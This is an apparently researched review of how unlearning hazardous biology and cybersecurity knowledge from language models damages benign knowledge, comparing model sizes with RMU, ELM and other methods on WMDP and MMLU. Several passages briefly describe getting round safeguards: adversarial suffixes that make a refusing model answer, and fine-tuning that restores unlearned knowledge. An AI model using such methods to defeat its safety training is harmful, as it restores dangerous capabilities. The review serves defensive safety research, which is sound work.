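# Loss of general knowledge when language models unlearn hazardous knowledge, and how it varies with model size

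## Background: what is removed, what should stay, and how the loss is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It does this with a mathematical function that has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Model size means the number of parameters. During training, the model makes predictions about an enormous body of writing, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the model's predictions. When the trained model processes a sentence, it computes further numbers, called internal activations, layer by layer. These differ from sentence to sentence, while the parameters stay fixed. What the model has learned about viruses or computer networks is stored somewhere in the parameters, in a form that people can't read directly.

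Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, a chosen body of knowledge. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), experts took up the idea around 2016 as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law. Developers now also consider it for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. But removing hazardous knowledge also removes benign knowledge. A model that has unlearned how to engineer a dangerous virus may also fail a student's question about how viruses replicate. Some researchers expect this side effect, called collateral loss, to increase as models grow, while others expect it to decrease.

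### Why not just train the model to refuse

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, and attackers have found many ways round it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested Yi-34B, a chat model with 34 billion parameters, on two hazardous questions that it refused to answer. When an automated search added strings of nonsense to each question, the model began to answer after fewer than 50 steps. A customer who can fine-tune a model (train it a little further) through a company's interface can also get round refusal training. Such attacks cannot recover knowledge that the model no longer has.

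A developer could instead filter hazardous text out of the training data, but only before an expensive training run, whereas unlearning works on an existing model. Li and colleagues concede that unlearning has a drawback, since much of the knowledge it removes is useful to defenders as well as attackers. They suggest that a company serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted virologists and security professionals, which would still leave a biology student with the unlearned model.

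### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which ends the influence of particular training data on the parameters, from suppression, which keeps content out of the model's outputs. Nobody can find a fact in the parameters and delete it like a row in a database. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows what can happen instead, using a small network that reports which attributes an input has and is then trained to stop reporting one of them. If that training changes only the final stage, which turns internal signals into answers, the earlier stage still encodes the attribute.

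Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "unlearning" for removal in a strict sense. Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the part of D whose influence should disappear) and R the retain set (the rest of D). Exact unlearning turns a model trained on D into one whose parameters follow the same probability distribution as those of a model trained from scratch on R. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by a small, stated distance.

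A model that had never read the forget set would presumably know somewhat less about neighbouring subjects too, so by this definition, not every point lost there is a fault of the unlearning method. Only a comparison with the retrained model could separate this expected loss from the damage the method does, and retraining is usually too expensive for large models.

Nobody can write down F for hazardous knowledge, because a model could piece together dangerous biology from thousands of individually harmless papers. In practice, the forget set is therefore a sample representing the field to be removed, and the retain set is a sample representing what should stay. Li and colleagues built their forget set from biology papers and passages on offensive computer security. Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text and holds them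 fixed on benign text. They prepared retain sets of general biology and general computing, but RMU worked better when the benign text was quite unlike the hazardous text, so they used Wikipedia articles instead. As a result, nothing in the retain set singled out introductory virology as something to keep.

Yoon and colleagues classify methods of this kind as obfuscation, and a result from Li and colleagues supports this. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on hazardous questions recovered. Most work on hazardous knowledge still uses "unlearning" for both removal and suppression, and a low test score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

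### WMDP and its three levels of hazard

The usual test of whether hazardous knowledge has gone is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark that Li and colleagues published alongside RMU. In its current version it has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. (The announcement on the web, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157 questions. That was the first release, and scores from it are not strictly comparable with later ones.)

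The design rests on a division of knowledge into three levels:

| Level | Biology | Cybersecurity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | What mitochondria do | Ransomware is a kind of malware | Keep |
| Precursor knowledge | Expert virology, such as protocols for reconstructing viruses | Reverse engineering of software | Test and remove |
| Weapons knowledge | A recipe for smallpox | The means to attack a power grid | Remove, but never publish |

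A public test of the bottom level would itself reveal how to make weapons, so WMDP's questions cover the middle level, meaning precursors, neighbours or components of the most dangerous knowledge. This approach assumes that unlearning the middle level also removes the bottom level. Li and colleagues checked this using 122 biology questions that reviewers had withheld as too sensitive. A 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports the assumption, but only for one model and one method. A model that fails WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that passes may still be unable to combine what it knows into useful help.

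The cybersecurity questions include 1,242 about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Many of these ask the model to interpret assembly code or network packets, which is closer to using a skill than recalling a fact. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology questions and 55.3% on the cybersecurity ones. Li and colleagues measured chemistry knowledge but did not try to make models unlearn it, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

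Collateral loss should be worst in adjacent knowledge, the benign knowledge closest to the target, such as introductory virology. *TOFU* (2024) supports the general idea with an experiment on fictitious writers. A 7-billion-parameter model first learned facts about these writers and then unlearned the facts about some of them. Its answers about the other fictitious writers deteriorated sharply, its answers about real writers deteriorated less, and its knowledge of world facts hardly changed.

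### MMLU and the trouble with its average

Researchers mostly use MMLU to measure how much general knowledge a model keeps after unlearning. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which has 15,908 four-option questions taken from practice exams and similar material. They cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test set contains 14,079 of the questions, with at least 100 per subject. Two of the subjects, virology and computer security, are closely related to the knowledge that WMDP targets.

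Papers usually report a single MMLU average, which can hide a large loss in one subject. Suppose a model falls from 80% to 25%, the level of random guessing, on a subject with 100 questions. The average over all 14,079 questions drops by only 0.4 points, or just under one point if every subject counts equally. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied RMU to a 7-billion-parameter model: virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, but the MMLU average fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. *PreUnlearn* (2026) argues more broadly that evaluations of unlearning are too coarse, and measures losses within the same field separately from losses in distant ones.

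A score based on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points at 50% accuracy, so a small drop in one subject may be noise. Many of the virology questions are also flawed. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 100 questions from every subject. They found errors in 57 of the 100 virology questions, most often a wrong answer key, compared with an estimated 6.5% of questions in MMLU as a whole. These errors limit how high strong models can score. Llama 3.1 scored 58% on virology with 70 billion parameters and 57% with 405 billion, but both versions scored 93% on the questions without errors.

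That matters for any comparison across model sizes, because a model that knows more virology scores only slightly higher for it. Also, when the answer key is wrong, a model that knows the subject tends to choose the true answer and be marked wrong, while a model that guesses is marked right a quarter of the time. Unlearning can therefore raise the score on questions with wrong keys, which hides some of the drop on questions with correct ones.

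### Three measures of loss

Let A0 be a model's accuracy on benign questions before unlearning and A1 its accuracy afterwards, both in percent. The plainest measure is percentage points lost:

A0 − A1

This ignores how much the model knew to begin with. Above-chance share lost corrects for that by dividing by the accuracy the model had above guessing:

(A0 − A1) / (A0 − 25)

The two can disagree about which model suffered more. Here is an invented case:

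| Model | Before | After | Points lost | Above-chance share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 35% | 30% | 5 | 50% |
| Large | 75% | 65% | 10 | 20% |

The large model lost twice as many points, but the small model lost a larger share of what it knew, half compared with a fifth. The share is usually the better guide to how targeted the removal was, but it becomes unreliable when a model scores close to what guessing would give. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested the 2020 model GPT-3, the version with 2.7 billion parameters scored 25.9%, so a loss of half a point would count as more than half of its knowledge. The 6.7-billion version scored 24.9%, which is below the guessing level, so the formula has no meaning for it.

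Neither formula accounts for how much hazardous knowledge the model lost. Say the small model's hazardous score fell from 40% to 35% and the large model's from 70% to 30%. The small model lost a third of its above-chance hazardous accuracy and the large one almost nine tenths, so the large one would be expected to lose more points on benign questions. Matched forgetting corrects for this by running the method at several strengths on each model, recording both scores each time, and comparing benign losses where the degree of removal is the same. If a gentler setting took the large model's hazardous score from 70% to 55%, also a loss of a third of its above-chance accuracy, its benign score might fall only from 75% to 73%. The large model would then have the smaller benign loss on both formulas.

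A comparison can match either the final hazardous score or the share removed, as in the example, and the two choices may give different rankings. Someone worried about misuse would match the final score, because it measures what the model can still answer. Someone interested in mechanism might match the share removed.

### What size might do

One hypothesis is that a larger model has room to store fields of knowledge separately. Models represent features (roughly, concepts) as directions in the space of activations, and these directions overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that the typical overlap is inversely proportional to the square root of a model's width (the number of activations in a layer), so a model four times as wide has half the overlap. With less overlap, scrambling one concept could disturb others less.

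Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, come closest to testing this. They removed selected training images from image classifiers, varying the width within each architecture and retuning each unlearning method at every width. In networks wide enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, unlearning usually made privacy much better or an unwanted bias much smaller, with a modest loss of test accuracy. Unlearning could change these networks' decisions close to the forgotten images without changing them elsewhere. But forgetting a thousand images is a different task from forgetting a field of science, and language models do not fit their training text nearly as closely.

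There is also weak evidence of this from WMDP itself. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off attention heads, components that move information between words, to see which ones the WMDP scores depended on. In Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the same one or two heads mattered for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The paper found no such shared heads in the 8-billion-parameter model and suggests that field-specific heads may emerge only at larger scale. However, it found no clean field-specific heads in that model either, so it shows only that one kind of sharing is absent there.

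Larger size could instead make hazardous knowledge harder to separate from general knowledge, if larger models connect fields more densely. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models align related features so that they share information, rather than keeping important features apart. Bioweapons knowledge might then be harder to remove cleanly from a model that represents more of its relations to ordinary virology. This is conjecture, since the paper is about geometry and not unlearning. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) uses the name "the entanglement intuition" for a related and common belief, that shared structure makes removal more damaging. It observes that earlier studies tested this belief only indirectly, with the model held fixed.

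Larger models also have more benign knowledge to lose. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) questioned models at length in three domains and recovered 27.3% of a common pool of knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter model, 36.9% from a 70-billion one and 39.0% from a 405-billion one. If unlearning destroyed the same fraction of benign knowledge at every size, larger models would lose more points of accuracy but the same share of their above-chance accuracy. If larger models instead have room to store benign and hazardous knowledge separately, they should lose a smaller share than small models that have forgotten hazardous knowledge to the same degree.

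Larger models may also resist unlearning more. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) unlearned facts about well-known people from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and concludes that larger models hold on to unwanted information "more stubbornly". General abilities stayed stable at all three sizes. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that handle images as well as text. The 13-billion-parameter version kept more of what it should keep than the 7-billion version, but was also harder to make forget. If the larger model has forgotten less, comparing retention scores alone makes its unlearning look better than it was.

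A larger model might reach a low hazardous score by suppressing the knowledge rather than removing it. Unlearning would then look selective, with the dangerous answers gone and everything else intact, because little had left the parameters. No measure of benign loss can detect this. Researchers have to try to recover the knowledge, for instance by fine-tuning, and try equally hard at each model size.

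### Why two released models do not isolate size

Released models differ in training data, architecture and later tuning as well as in size, and any of these can matter more than size. In the original MMLU results, for example, UnifiedQA, which has 11 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on question answering, scored 48.9%, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 43.9%. So if the same unlearning method affects a small released model and a large one differently, size may not be the reason.

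The same is true of unlearning. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) removed information about individuals from several models that take both images and text. After unlearning with one standard method, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 54.8% on the people to be forgotten and 66.5% on those to be retained, while the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 scored 58.1% and 90.5%. The slightly smaller model retained far more at a similar level of forgetting, so size cannot be the reason.

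Comparing sizes within one model family helps only partly. In the same study, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL forgot more than the 4-billion-parameter version and retained much less, 64.0% against 93.7%. Because the two models did not forget the same amount, these results don't show which was more selective. The paper concludes that neither the direction nor the magnitude of the size effect carries over reliably from one architecture to another. The range of sizes tested is also narrow, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that experiments have mostly used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Some larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters on each word, so "size" can mean the total or the active number.

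The cleanest way to compare model sizes is to train a series of models from scratch with one recipe. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) did this at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, to build in separable knowledge during training. But the larger models were also trained on more text, as in any efficient training run, so size was not the only difference between them.

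## Representation misdirection applied to three models of different size

When Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024, they applied it to three chat models that other developers had released. Zephyr-7B has 7 billion parameters and Yi-34B has 34 billion. Mixtral-8x7B is a mixture of experts with about 47 billion parameters in total, of which it uses about 13 billion on each token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers removed hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from all three models and measured the loss of harmless knowledge with MMLU, including its virology and computer security questions.

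The 34-billion-parameter model lost more of this adjacent knowledge than the 7-billion-parameter model, and the mixture-of-experts model lost the least. These results don't isolate the effect of size, because the three runs also differed in several other ways, including their RMU settings.

### How RMU works

RMU is a kind of fine-tuning that works on a model's activations instead of its answers. It runs the same text through two copies of the model, one frozen and one being trained, and compares their activations at one chosen layer. In Zephyr-7B, each copy's activations at that layer are 4,096 numbers per token.

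The method first draws a random vector, with one number between 0 and 1 for each activation, and scales it to a length of 1. The resulting vector, u, stays the same throughout training. Multiplying u by a constant c gives c·u, a meaningless target of length c.

On hazardous text, training pulls the changing copy's activations towards that target. The forget loss measures how far away they still are:

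forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

M(t) stands for the changing copy's activations on token t, and the double bars for the length of a vector. On benign text, training holds the activations where they were. If M0(t) stands for the frozen copy's activations, the retain loss is:

retain loss = average over benign tokens of ‖M(t) − M0(t)‖²

Training minimises the two together:

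total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The weight α sets how heavily the loss penalizes changes to the model's activations on benign text. Suppose a layer had only two activations and the target c·u was (6, 8). A hazardous token with activations (1, 2) would contribute 5² + 6² = 61 to the forget loss. If one activation on a benign token drifted by 0.1, it would contribute only 0.01 to the retain loss, but with an α of 1,200 even that small change would add 1,200 × 0.01 = 12 to the total loss.

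Li and colleagues computed both losses at a single layer and changed only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory on large models. Within those layers they changed only the MLPs, which researchers believe hold much of a model's factual knowledge. They computed the losses at layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and Mixtral and layer 15 in Yi-34B, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the way through each model. To remove two fields at once, they alternated between updates on biology text and cybersecurity text. They tried 150, 300 and 500 updates, far fewer than in the original training.

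They think this works because later layers have difficulty processing long activation vectors. In Yi-34B, the length of the activations on hazardous text rose sharply after about 200 unlearning updates. The direction of the vectors seems to matter much less. The first version of the method, called CUT, steered activations in a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. Further experiments showed that its effect came from the increase in length, and that a random direction worked equally well.

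However, the direction has to stay fixed. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested this on Zephyr-7B with a close variant of RMU that adds the random vector to the original activations instead of replacing them. With one fixed vector, the average WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. When they drew a new vector at every update, it fell only to 53.1%, and the direction of the activations barely changed. They attribute this to successive updates pushing in unrelated directions and undoing each other.

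This procedure changes how the model processes any text that resembles the forget set, including harmless questions about viruses, because it has no step that identifies dangerous facts. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found that a single word from the forget set can disrupt an unlearned model's answer to a benign question. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model. Virology questions contain many such words, so some damage to the model's answers to them is to be expected at any model size.

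### Wikipedia as the retain set

The retain loss can protect only knowledge represented in the retain set, which in these runs was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues did not use their biology papers and computing texts as retain data because text so similar to the forget set might cause the model to relearn what it had just unlearned.

The biology papers would probably not have protected virology well anyway, because Li and colleagues used keywords to exclude the topics of the WMDP biology questions. Those topics include dual-use virology and research on viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells), each with 228 of the 1,273 questions. The computing texts came from searches for subjects such as databases, operating systems and web development, but not security. The search terms for the cybersecurity forget set included "fuzzing", "network sniffing" and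 "dynamic analysis", which defenders use as well as attackers.

After unlearning, Yi-34B's activations on the unused texts stayed close to the original model's, so holding activations fixed on Wikipedia articles seems to protect ordinary biology and computing too. This check does not show where the protection stops. A larger model might represent the difference between textbook virology and weapons work more sharply, but the training objective does not encourage it to use that difference, because the retain set contains so little virology.

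### Scores before and after

All the scores in this table are percentages, except for MT-Bench, which tests conversation and has GPT-4 mark the answers.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
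| MMLU average | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

After unlearning, all three models scored close to the guessing level on the hazardous questions and lost only one or two points on the MMLU average. Scores in adjacent subjects fell much further. In virology, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B both dropped to about the guessing level. In computer security, Yi-34B had been 19 points ahead of Zephyr-7B, but unlearning removed almost all of that lead, leaving Yi-34B at 46% and Zephyr-7B at 45%. In college biology, Yi-34B kept a lead of about 21 points.

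In terms of the above-chance share lost, the results are:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 84% | 89% | 82% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 83% | 84% | 79% |
| MMLU average | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| MMLU virology | 97% | 108% | 63% |
| MMLU computer security | 50% | 64% | 40% |
| MMLU college biology | 11% | 8% | 2% |
| MMLU college computer science | 4% | 16% | gain of 8% |

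Yi-34B's share for virology is above 100% because its score fell slightly below the guessing level, which is probably chance.

College biology, which is further from the unlearning target than virology, is the only benign subject in which both larger models clearly lost a smaller share than Zephyr-7B. A larger model might retain more of the knowledge at this middle distance but no more of the knowledge closest to the target, though one subject is weak evidence for that.

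The loss also extended beyond the adjacent subjects. If the MMLU average counts every question equally, as it does in *ICCU* (2026), a later unlearning paper, Yi-34B's two-point fall means a net loss of about 280 correct answers out of 14,000. The four subjects in the table account for about 110 of those, mostly in virology and computer security, so the other 53 subjects would have lost about 170 between them. If the average instead gives each subject equal weight, the four subjects account for about three quarters of the fall.

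### Chemistry as a gauge of spillover

Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning because they were unsure how much it would harm general abilities. The largest category of chemistry questions, 127 of 408, tests general knowledge of materials and their properties, which may be hard to remove without such harm. They considered biology a better candidate because it includes mostly offensive knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, that a model could lose without much harm to legitimate work.

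Unlearning did not target chemistry, so the chemistry scores show how far the damage spread beyond the targeted subjects. Zephyr-7B's score did not fall, while Mixtral's fell by 0.5 points and Yi-34B's by 3.2. With 408 questions, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so even Yi-34B's loss could be noise. The questions cover hazardous precursor knowledge as well as ordinary science, so they are an imperfect measure of spillover, but the scores show no sign of a serious loss at any model size.

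### Other methods and other fields on the 7-billion-parameter model

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older methods, LLMU, SCRUB and SSD, on Zephyr-7B. LLMU trains the model to predict hazardous text badly. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to produce outputs that differ from the original's on hazardous text and match them on benign text. SSD shrinks the parameters that matter much more for hazardous text than for benign text.

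| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU virology | MMLU average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 52.4 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 37.4 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 40.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 25.9 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

The older methods did more general damage than RMU while removing much less hazardous knowledge. LLMU removed 40% of the model's above-chance MMLU accuracy but only 11% of its hazardous biology knowledge, and left it unable to hold a conversation. SSD reduced virology and overall MMLU accuracy by the same share, 53%, which looks like indiscriminate damage. It also lowered the chemistry score by 12 points, while RMU left it unchanged. RMU is precise by comparison, and its damage is concentrated in the subjects closest to the target.

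The comparison somewhat disadvantaged SCRUB and SSD, which were designed for image classifiers. SCRUB is also known to do badly without most of the relevant training data, which nobody has for a field of science. Because the three methods did so poorly on Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues did not test them on the larger models, so their results don't show whether size would have helped these methods more than it helped RMU.

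Using RMU to remove three ordinary fields from Zephyr-7B shows how much the loss depends on the target when the model stays the same. Removing economics lowered econometrics accuracy from 45.6% to 41.2%, a loss of 21% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing law lowered jurisprudence from 71.3% to 37.0%, a loss of 74%. Removing physics lowered mathematics from 34.6% to 29.2%, a loss of 56%, but this figure is unreliable because the original mathematics score was already fairly close to chance. In all three cases, the score on the target field fell to between 27% and 28%.

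With the same unlearning method, the same model lost between a fifth and three quarters of its knowledge in a neighbouring field, depending on the field. Presumably the losses differed because jurisprudence is closer to international and professional law than econometrics is to school economics. The share of virology that a model loses may likewise depend more on which topics WMDP includes as hazardous biology than on the model's number of parameters.

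### Does size explain the differences?

The subject tests are short, with 100 questions in computer security and about 170 in virology, but the drops are much too large to be sampling noise. Yi-34B's 38-point drop in computer security has a standard error of about 6 points.

The differences between models are another matter. This table treats every score as an independent sample, which probably overstates the error somewhat, because all the models answered the same questions:

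| Comparison | Difference in above-chance share lost | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Virology, Yi-34B and Zephyr-7B | 12 points | 16 points |
| Virology, Zephyr-7B and Mixtral | 34 points | 20 points |
| Virology, Yi-34B and Mixtral | 46 points | 19 points |
| Computer security, Yi-34B and Zephyr-7B | 14 points | 16 points |
| Computer security, Zephyr-7B and Mixtral | 10 points | 17 points |
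| Computer security, Yi-34B and Mixtral | 24 points | 13 points |

Only the virology difference between Yi-34B and Mixtral is more than twice its standard error. The evidence that Yi-34B lost a larger share than Zephyr-7B is weak in both subjects. In virology, both models had already fallen to the guessing level and could lose no more accuracy, so the comparison could hardly have shown a difference. The faulty answer keys in the virology test also make the comparison less reliable.

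Variation between unlearning runs is a bigger problem than sampling error, which reflects only the choice of questions. Li and colleagues report a single result for each model, with no error bars. *Beyond forgetting* gives an idea of how much results can vary, because Dang and colleagues used their random-vector variant on Zephyr-7B as a control in several experiments. The average WMDP score always ended between 25% and 27%, but the average MMLU score fell by anywhere from 2.0 to 5.7 points. The settings seem to have varied a little between these runs, but the MMLU losses still varied more for this one model than across the three models in Li and colleagues' table, where they range from 1.0 to 2.0 points.

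Then there are the settings that Li and colleagues chose for each model:

| Setting | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the retain loss, α | 1,200 | 350 | 1,600 |
| Length of the target, c | 6.5 | 300 | 300 |

They tuned these separately to get a good result from each model, which is reasonable if the aim is to show that the method works. But the models with a lower α, the weight that protects benign text, lost more. Yi-34B had the lowest α and lost the largest share of its knowledge of virology and computer security, while Mixtral had the highest and lost the smallest share. Because the two models had the same c, training penalized a given disturbance of benign text more than four times as heavily in Mixtral. The losses do not follow the order of model size, whether one counts Mixtral's 47 billion total parameters or its 13 billion active ones.

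Three models are too few to show that α caused the differences. The values are also hard to compare directly because the normal length of activations varies between models, so a target of length 300 may be extreme in one model and moderate in another. Adaptive RMU, a variant that Dang and colleagues describe, partly addresses this by setting the target's length in proportion to the normal length of the activations. A comparison across sizes would need a similar adjustment and a range of values for α.

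The models rank in the same order on forgetting. Yi-34B lost 89% of its above-chance score on hazardous biology, Zephyr-7B 84% and Mixtral 82%. Some of Mixtral's better retention might therefore come from weaker unlearning, though a difference of a few points in forgetting seems unlikely to explain a 34-point gap in virology by itself. Confirming this would require comparing the models at matched levels of forgetting, which isn't possible because Li and colleagues tested intermediate settings only on Zephyr-7B.

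The models also come from different developers, who used different training data. Zephyr-7B and Mixtral are the most closely related, because Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, which Mistral AI made along with Mixtral. Mixtral, the larger of the two, lost a smaller share in both adjacent subjects, as expected if size helped. But Mixtral also has a different architecture, which splits layers into experts, and this might itself help to keep fields of knowledge separate.

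Finally, low scores may reflect suppression more than removal, and the degree may vary with model size. Li and colleagues looked for remaining knowledge with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the right answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing on both Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They also ran an automated attack on the unlearned Yi-34B for 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing and produced only gibberish. These results are encouraging, but a probe would struggle with scrambled activations even if the knowledge were still in the parameters. Fine-tuning is a harder test, and it brought the cybersecurity knowledge back in Mistral-7B, the only model they tried it on. We therefore don't know whether the larger models kept more or less of the hazardous knowledge in a recoverable form.

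### Later runs on several models

Later work has added more models, though mostly small ones. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, ran RMU on Zephyr-7B and two versions of Llama3-8B as a baseline for their own method, ELM. ELM compares the model's predictions when a passage follows a phrase such as "As an expert in bioweapons" with its predictions after "As a novice in bioweapons", then trains the model to shift towards the novice predictions. A retain loss keeps the model's predictions on other text the same.

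| Method | Model | WMDP biology | MMLU average | Above-chance share of MMLU lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 30.5 | 58.5 → 57.5 | 3% |
| RMU | Llama3-8B | 71.2 → 49.4 | 62.1 → 40.1 | 59% |
| RMU | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 46.2 | 63.7 → 56.5 | 19% |
| ELM | Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 58.5 → 56.6 | 6% |
| ELM | Llama3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 62.1 → 57.2 | 13% |
| ELM | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 | 5% |
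| ELM | Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 32.7 | 80.8 → 78.8 | 4% |

The RMU rows show that comparisons between released models need caution. At nearly the same size, the loss on MMLU ranges from 1 point to 22, and the models that lost more general knowledge also forgot less of the hazardous knowledge. The two Llama models differ only in that one was trained further as an assistant, yet one lost three times as many points as the other. Researchers testing their own method may not tune a rival method as carefully as its inventors would, so these figures could understate how well RMU works. Dang and colleagues, in *Beyond forgetting*, got a much better result on the instruction-tuned Llama with their variant. MMLU fell by only 1.1 points, while the average WMDP score fell from 58.7% to 34.0%.

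The ELM rows are more useful for judging the effect of size because all four models lost a similar share of their hazardous biology knowledge, between 82% and 88%. The 32-billion-parameter model lost the smallest share of its MMLU score, but only by a point or two compared with Zephyr-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama. The gap between the two Llama versions is 8 points. If size helped here, it seems to have helped less than assistant training.

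Gandikota and colleagues also applied ELM to Llama3-70B, whose score on hazardous biology fell from 82.4% to 32.1%. Its MMLU average afterwards was 75.7%. They found that small models needed an extra training term to keep writing fluently about the erased subject, while the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models did not, and they infer that larger models have "more precise internal classifiers". This is a reason to expect more targeted removal from larger models, since ELM depends on the model's ability to tell which text belongs to the target field. But the observation concerns fluency on the erased subject, not knowledge of related subjects. They compared scores on related subjects only for Zephyr-7B, where both ELM and RMU caused some loss.

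*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives RMU results for the widest range of model sizes, from Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, to Yi-34B. The average MMLU score fell by 18.4 points in Zephyr-7B and by only 2.0 in Yi-34B. This gap may overstate the benefit of size, because it seems to compare a good run by Li and colleagues on the larger model with a bad run by Wang, Liu and colleagues on the smaller one. The Yi-34B figures match those of Li and colleagues except for the biology score after unlearning, so they probably do not come from a new run. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues had found a loss of only 1.0 point, and the new run also removed less of the hazardous knowledge than theirs did.

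Wang and colleagues also tested their own method, UUE, which restricts the changes to directions that barely affect activations on benign text. With UUE, Phi-1.5 lost 12% of its above-chance MMLU score, Zephyr-7B lost 34% and Yi-34B lost 3%. The largest model again lost the least, but the smallest lost less than the middle one. UUE also removed different shares of the above-chance score on hazardous biology, from 45% in Phi-1.5 to 70% in Zephyr-7B. As with ELM, the MMLU figures are averages over the whole benchmark.

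Nobody appears to have published separate scores for virology and computer security after applying RMU to a model with 70 billion parameters or more. Newer variants, such as the one in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), are designed to disturb only selected features of the activations, and some researchers have run RMU on small models they trained from scratch. For large models, the subject-level evidence on RMU still comes from the 2024 table, in which the two models above 7 billion parameters gave conflicting results.

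## More selective unlearning of an 8-billion-parameter model

The loss of benign knowledge also depends on the unlearning method, even for a model of a given size. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, developed a method meant to change only what is distinctive about each hazardous fact. They used it to remove facts about biology and cybersecurity from Llama-3.1-8B, and stopped once the model had become 0.1% worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Older methods removed far less, even when the limit was 3%.

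So a model of this size can lose specific hazardous facts with little general damage. Sondej and Yang did not test whether it kept its knowledge of virology and computer security. In experiments that did test neighbouring subjects, changing only the forget set could more than double the loss of knowledge in the same model.

### Why unlearning one fact damages others

Starting with a harmless fact, Sondej and Yang computed the update (the change to the parameters) that would make a small Llama model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". By their measure, the same update weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, and less related facts, such as what diamonds contain, only about 8% as strongly. A model can become less likely to answer "Paris" in many ways, including by losing the concept of a capital, and an ordinary update does a little of each.

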